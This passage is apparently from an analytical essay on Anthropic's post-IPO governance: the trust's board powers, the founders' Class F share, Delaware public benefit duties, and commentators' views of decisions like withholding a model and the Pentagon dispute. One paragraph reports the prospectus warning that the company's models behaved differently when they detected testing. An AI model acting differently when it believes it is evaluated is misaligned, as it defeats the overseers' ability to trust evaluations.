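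Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the S-1's cover states that the trust "generally" elects a majority. Under the consent rule, however, the trust and the founders can each be sure of three seats, and the seventh director, whose vote would give either side a majority, must be acceptable to both. The trust could not remove that director on its own, even if the director later sided with the founders on every question.

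Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's voting power has therefore helped a founder gain a say over the trust's choice of director.

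Even with four reliable directors, the trust could influence the company only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Replacing directors takes time, and a model that the trustees wanted to stop might already be in use by then.

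Nor do the trustees answer to an outside body. The trust is a "purpose trust", which Morley and colleagues explain is run to achieve a purpose and not to benefit particular people, so it has no ordinary beneficiaries to complain if the trustees neglect their work. Trustees elect their own successors. Four of the five seats have occupants:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
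- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group of trustees looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That seems a fair description of the four trustees' careers, though people with such experience may be better than a machine learning researcher at saying no to a chief executive. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, calls the design "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character and notes that the founders helped pick the first ones.

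The founders' power does not depend on how much of the company they own. The seven together hold roughly 10% of the stock, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they all do so, their combined stake will fall to about 2%, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the votes, and issuing new stock cannot dilute that. Holders of Class A stock therefore "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg. One exception is when most of the co-founders can't agree, in which case the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

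The Class F share lapses once the company has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. Class A stockholders will then have real votes, but the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so they cannot replace all of their directors at one meeting. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Amending the purpose and overriding the trust

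To change its public benefit purpose, Anthropic must amend its charter. Under section 242 of the DGCL, the board must propose the amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting power must then approve it. A PBC can give up its status in the same way. Delaware used to require a supermajority of stockholders, most recently two-thirds, before a PBC could drop or alter its public benefit, but the legislature repealed that rule in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded.

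Under these default rules, the co-founders' single share would decide the stockholder vote, even if every public stockholder opposed a new purpose. The founders would also need board approval, which would take at least one vote besides those of the three directors they elect, assuming all seven voted. The trust could not change the purpose by itself either, since the founders would vote the amendment down. So the purpose is fairly safe while the founders and the trust disagree, but has little protection if they agree on a change. Directors who proposed abandoning it would still owe the balancing duty, but the safe harbor would cover that decision too.

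A charter can set stricter approval requirements than the statute, and Anthropic's does so for at least some of its governance provisions. Class E stock gives employees a vote on specified protections. If the purpose clause is one of them, the founders would need the support of both the employees and the board to change it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The exact majorities are in the restated charter and in the trust and founders' agreements, which Anthropic also filed with the S-1 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

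Employees may be a real check on the founders, since they know the technology and many joined because of the company's mission. But they work for the people whose proposals they would be voting on, and many own stock whose price could rise if the company relaxed its limits. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, so a researcher who left for a competitor in protest would lose the vote.

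Older accounts of the trust describe rules that no longer apply. In 2023 the trust elected one of five directors, with the number it elected due to rise in stages to three. AI Lab Watch found that the 2024 charter let stockholders change the provisions on the trust if they reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold". The charter of September 2026, the last before the listing, gave the trust four of the seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), found nothing in that charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The writer presumed that the trust agreement, which was then secret, gave stockholders some way to dissolve the trust.

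If someone who did not share Anthropic's mission took control of the Class T stock from the trust, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. But the new holder could choose directors with a very different idea of what benefits humanity, and a stockholder who objected would have to overcome the safe harbor.

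## What commentators say the status obliges Anthropic to do

Commentators disagree widely about what the balancing duty requires. Anthropic's officers have described it mainly as a freedom. Some academics treat it as a real requirement, but one for which the company sets its own standard, and others doubt that it has changed what the company does.

### Permission to put safety first

In its 2023 post, Anthropic valued PBC status for the "legal latitude" it gives directors. Daniela Amodei, one of the company's officers, described that latitude in practical terms in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a clip from a talk. Asked what Anthropic owes its investors, she said the founders had considered becoming a nonprofit, a limited liability company or a conventional corporation. They chose a PBC because it could issue shares and sell products while pursuing a social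 mission. If Anthropic held back a future "Claude 7" because it doubted the model was safe enough, she said, it would be "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits". She thought a conventional company would run a much bigger risk.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the status was "a flexibility, not a mandate" and said he knew of no way for the public to sue over it. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2025) writes that Anthropic chose the status because ordinary fiduciary duties might have made it hard for directors to put safety first.

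Two Harvard researchers, Fried and Reiter (2026), make a good legal case for this reading in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. A conventional board can get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. A PBC's board, they write, can do so in ways that are "substantial, salient, and ongoing". Directors could weigh the three interests equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. These figures are for OpenAI's board, but the same statute governs Anthropic's. The *Drakes Landing* ruling, issued two months after they wrote, supports them.

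Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's directors could also use this freedom to favor investors every time. Amodei's "somewhat" is accurate, since a conventional board that delayed a risky model would probably win in court too. She also cited the clothing company Patagonia as a profitable PBC, but Patagonia has no outside investors, as Fried and Reiter note, so it avoids the conflict her questioner had in mind.

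Israel's phrase describes fairly well what a plaintiff could win, but it misstates the statute, because a board that never considered the public benefit would be breaking the law even if nobody could prove it.

### A duty to balance with no fixed measure

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) credits Anthropic's PBC structure with having "made safety an obligation rather than just a marketing narrative". This overstates the obligation, because the purpose clause does not mention safety, and directors who weigh a safety benefit may still decide that other interests outweigh it.

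The experts whom Ortutay interviewed for the Associated Press in November 2026 take a middle position, that the board has to balance competing interests but the company largely chooses how to measure its own success. Sarah Kreps worries about how competition will affect that judgment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become more careful about dangerous questions, and she wonders whether the companies will "rethink some of those guardrails" as they compete with open-source Chinese models that answer almost anything. If a board loosened a safeguard and revised its definition of success in the same year, a stockholder who read only the company's benefit reports might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

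There is still a decent case for leaving the measure to the company. Humanity's long-term benefit has no agreed unit, as profit does. Any weights that Delaware fixed in advance would have to suit an eyewear seller as well as an AI developer, and a judge has no special skill in deciding whether three months of extra testing are worth $3 billion. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, adds in a Fortune essay that Anthropic understands its technology better than any regulator does (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*). But that expertise is a stronger reason to let the company choose its measures than to let it grade its own results.

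The duty also binds only directors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If executives decide most releases, directors do most of their balancing when they approve policies and supervise the chief executive.

### Doubts that structure changes conduct

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University, compares three developers that all claim to benefit humanity but have different legal forms. Google is a conventional corporation, OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company and then to a PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. Lévesque examines the companies' conduct under these structures and concludes that all of them end up "resolving any tensions in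 favor of financial interest".

Lévesque stresses Anthropic's need for capital. The company had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. When announcing the report, Lévesque said the approaching stock market listing makes the pressure to raise money worse. Mowshowitz's reading of the company's registration statement is more mixed. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it did not urgently need cash in October, but it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

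The comparison somewhat supports the view that legal form matters less than money. If a conventional corporation and two PBCs behave alike, the PBC statute has probably had little effect. But three companies are a small sample, and these three differ in age, founders and customers. Anthropic has been a PBC since it was founded, so nobody can compare its conduct before and after it became one. Because the conclusion includes the word "any", a single costly decision in the public's favor would contradict it.

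Lévesque looks for ways to enforce the companies' missions because their corporate structure alone does not. Others have named government as the main means of enforcement. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but that no corporate structure was adequate for governing AI. He wanted binding regulation.

The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) theorizes that market pressure gradually destroys a company's social mission, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". It cites OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but Microsoft and the staff forced his return. It leaves open whether Anthropic will hold to its own mission.

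Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, has studied the same problem. In Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a Lawfare podcast interview from November 10, he discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Tallarita said that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its earnings, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back.

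Investors can't outvote the founders, so employees may matter more. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold stock worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Tallarita thinks founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The PBC statute does not prevent such an alliance, and the resulting decision could be lawful under the safe harbor.

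### The opposite worry

Fried and Reiter define a mission's guardians as people who can override investors and who choose their own successors. They agree that guardians may do too little, but focus more on those who do too much. They find only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

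When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, divestment by several US states and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel indefinitely. The board had hurt investors and brought about the result it was trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did much the same when they fired Altman, since he returned and the directors most worried about safety left.

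By this standard, Fried and Reiter judge Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's directors never have to ignore profit, and a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that guardians who fear removal will back off when investors strongly object, but that the arrangement was untested.

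"Better" here means less likely to end in a crisis that harms both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter concede that the kill switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. Someone who cares mainly about the public could prefer OpenAI's structure based on the same facts. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

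Fried and Reiter's argument also needs updating, because they wrote in May, when the terms of the kill switch were secret. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Any one founder can therefore block outside investors from removing the trustees. The founders have more power over the trustees, and outside investors less, than Fried and Reiter supposed.

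### The machinery Gadinis wants

In his Fortune essay, Gadinis accepts that PBC status and the trust can protect Anthropic's directors from the market, but he thinks the company needs more than protection to fulfill its promises. It must also write rules for contested questions, apply them openly to real decisions, and monitor and report its failures. He rates Anthropic highly on the first two. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and two rival laboratories adopted similar frameworks within months.

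Monitoring is the weak point. Gadinis cites corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew of the trouble long before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

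Two weeks before the essay appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This is an improvement on Anthropic assessing its own work, but the PBC statute does not require it.

Monitoring affects directors' legal position because the safe harbor protects only informed decisions. Delaware law also requires the directors of every corporation, PBC or not, to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them. A complete failure to do so counts as disloyalty, which exculpation does not cover. For a company whose main risk is its own product, this duty may constrain directors more than the duty to balance does.

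### Decisions that cost money

Anthropic's conduct offers some evidence on these disagreements. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", a passage Gadinis quotes. The model was apparently Mythos, which Anthropic withheld and then released selectively in the spring of 2026. The company has an obvious interest in telling this story to potential investors, though a false account in a prospectus would expose it to lawsuits.

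If the account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every tension ends in favor of money. But the delay was temporary, and Gadinis describes Anthropic's business as selling trust to banks, insurers and drugmakers. A company with those customers might delay a dangerous model for purely commercial reasons.

The dispute with the Pentagon is a better test. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which threatens its sales to the military and its contractors. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The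 Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic has kept its limits despite a public and continuing cost, which comes close to the kind of sacrifice that Fried and Reiter think only a PBC can openly make. Still, no commentator seems to have tied the refusal to the balancing duty. Gadinis presents it as a company defending rules it wrote for itself, and the court rulings depended on free speech and on whether Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. The purpose clause did not require the refusal either. Directors could have cited the word "responsibly" to support it, or cited the company's stated aim of keeping democracies ahead in AI to justify accepting the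 government's terms.

Critics point to a different decision as evidence that Anthropic puts commercial interests first. Anthropic used to pause work on a model that it might classify as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would stop pausing if a competitor released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fried and Reiter cite. They attribute the change to competition and don't connect it to the balancing duty either.

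The change suited the company's finances, and it might also have been defensible on public grounds. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a pause at Anthropic may protect nobody. Fried and Reiter make a similar point when they warn that other firms will seize whatever a cautious firm gives up. An informed board could have relaxed the policy without breaching section 365, whichever reason it gave more weight.

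Conduct alone cannot show that the duty caused a decision. The founders' convictions, their control of the votes, the wishes of staff and the value of a reputation for caution could each explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos or resisted the Pentagon. Nor does the relaxed pause policy prove that the directors ignored their duty. Board minutes would be better evidence if they showed that directors expected a decision to leave stockholders poorer in the long run and approved it because of the public benefit. Sharma suggests that investors also check whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target.

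### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

Much of what people admire or criticize in Anthropic's conduct lies outside the PBC statute. The statute requires balancing and reporting to stockholders, but it does not require a Responsible Scaling Policy, limits on military use, outside evaluators or the pledge to keep Claude free of advertising. Other laws or contracts may make some of these commitments binding, but Anthropic could abandon them all and remain a PBC.

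The same is true of its promise to give at least 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, to a public benefit fund. A conventional corporation could make the same gift, since Delaware lets any corporation donate to public causes. The founders' giving pledges are personal, so they are even weaker evidence of the company's legal obligations.

A gift of this size would be good evidence that Anthropic is willing to share its wealth, but poor evidence that it develops AI responsibly, the purpose named in its charter. A board could fund hospitals generously and still release a model that helps attackers break into hospital computer systems.

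On the first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei made a promise closer to that purpose. NPR reported him saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and as making any wider slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. Amodei's promise is the stronger commitment, but the balancing duty does not oblige the board to keep it.
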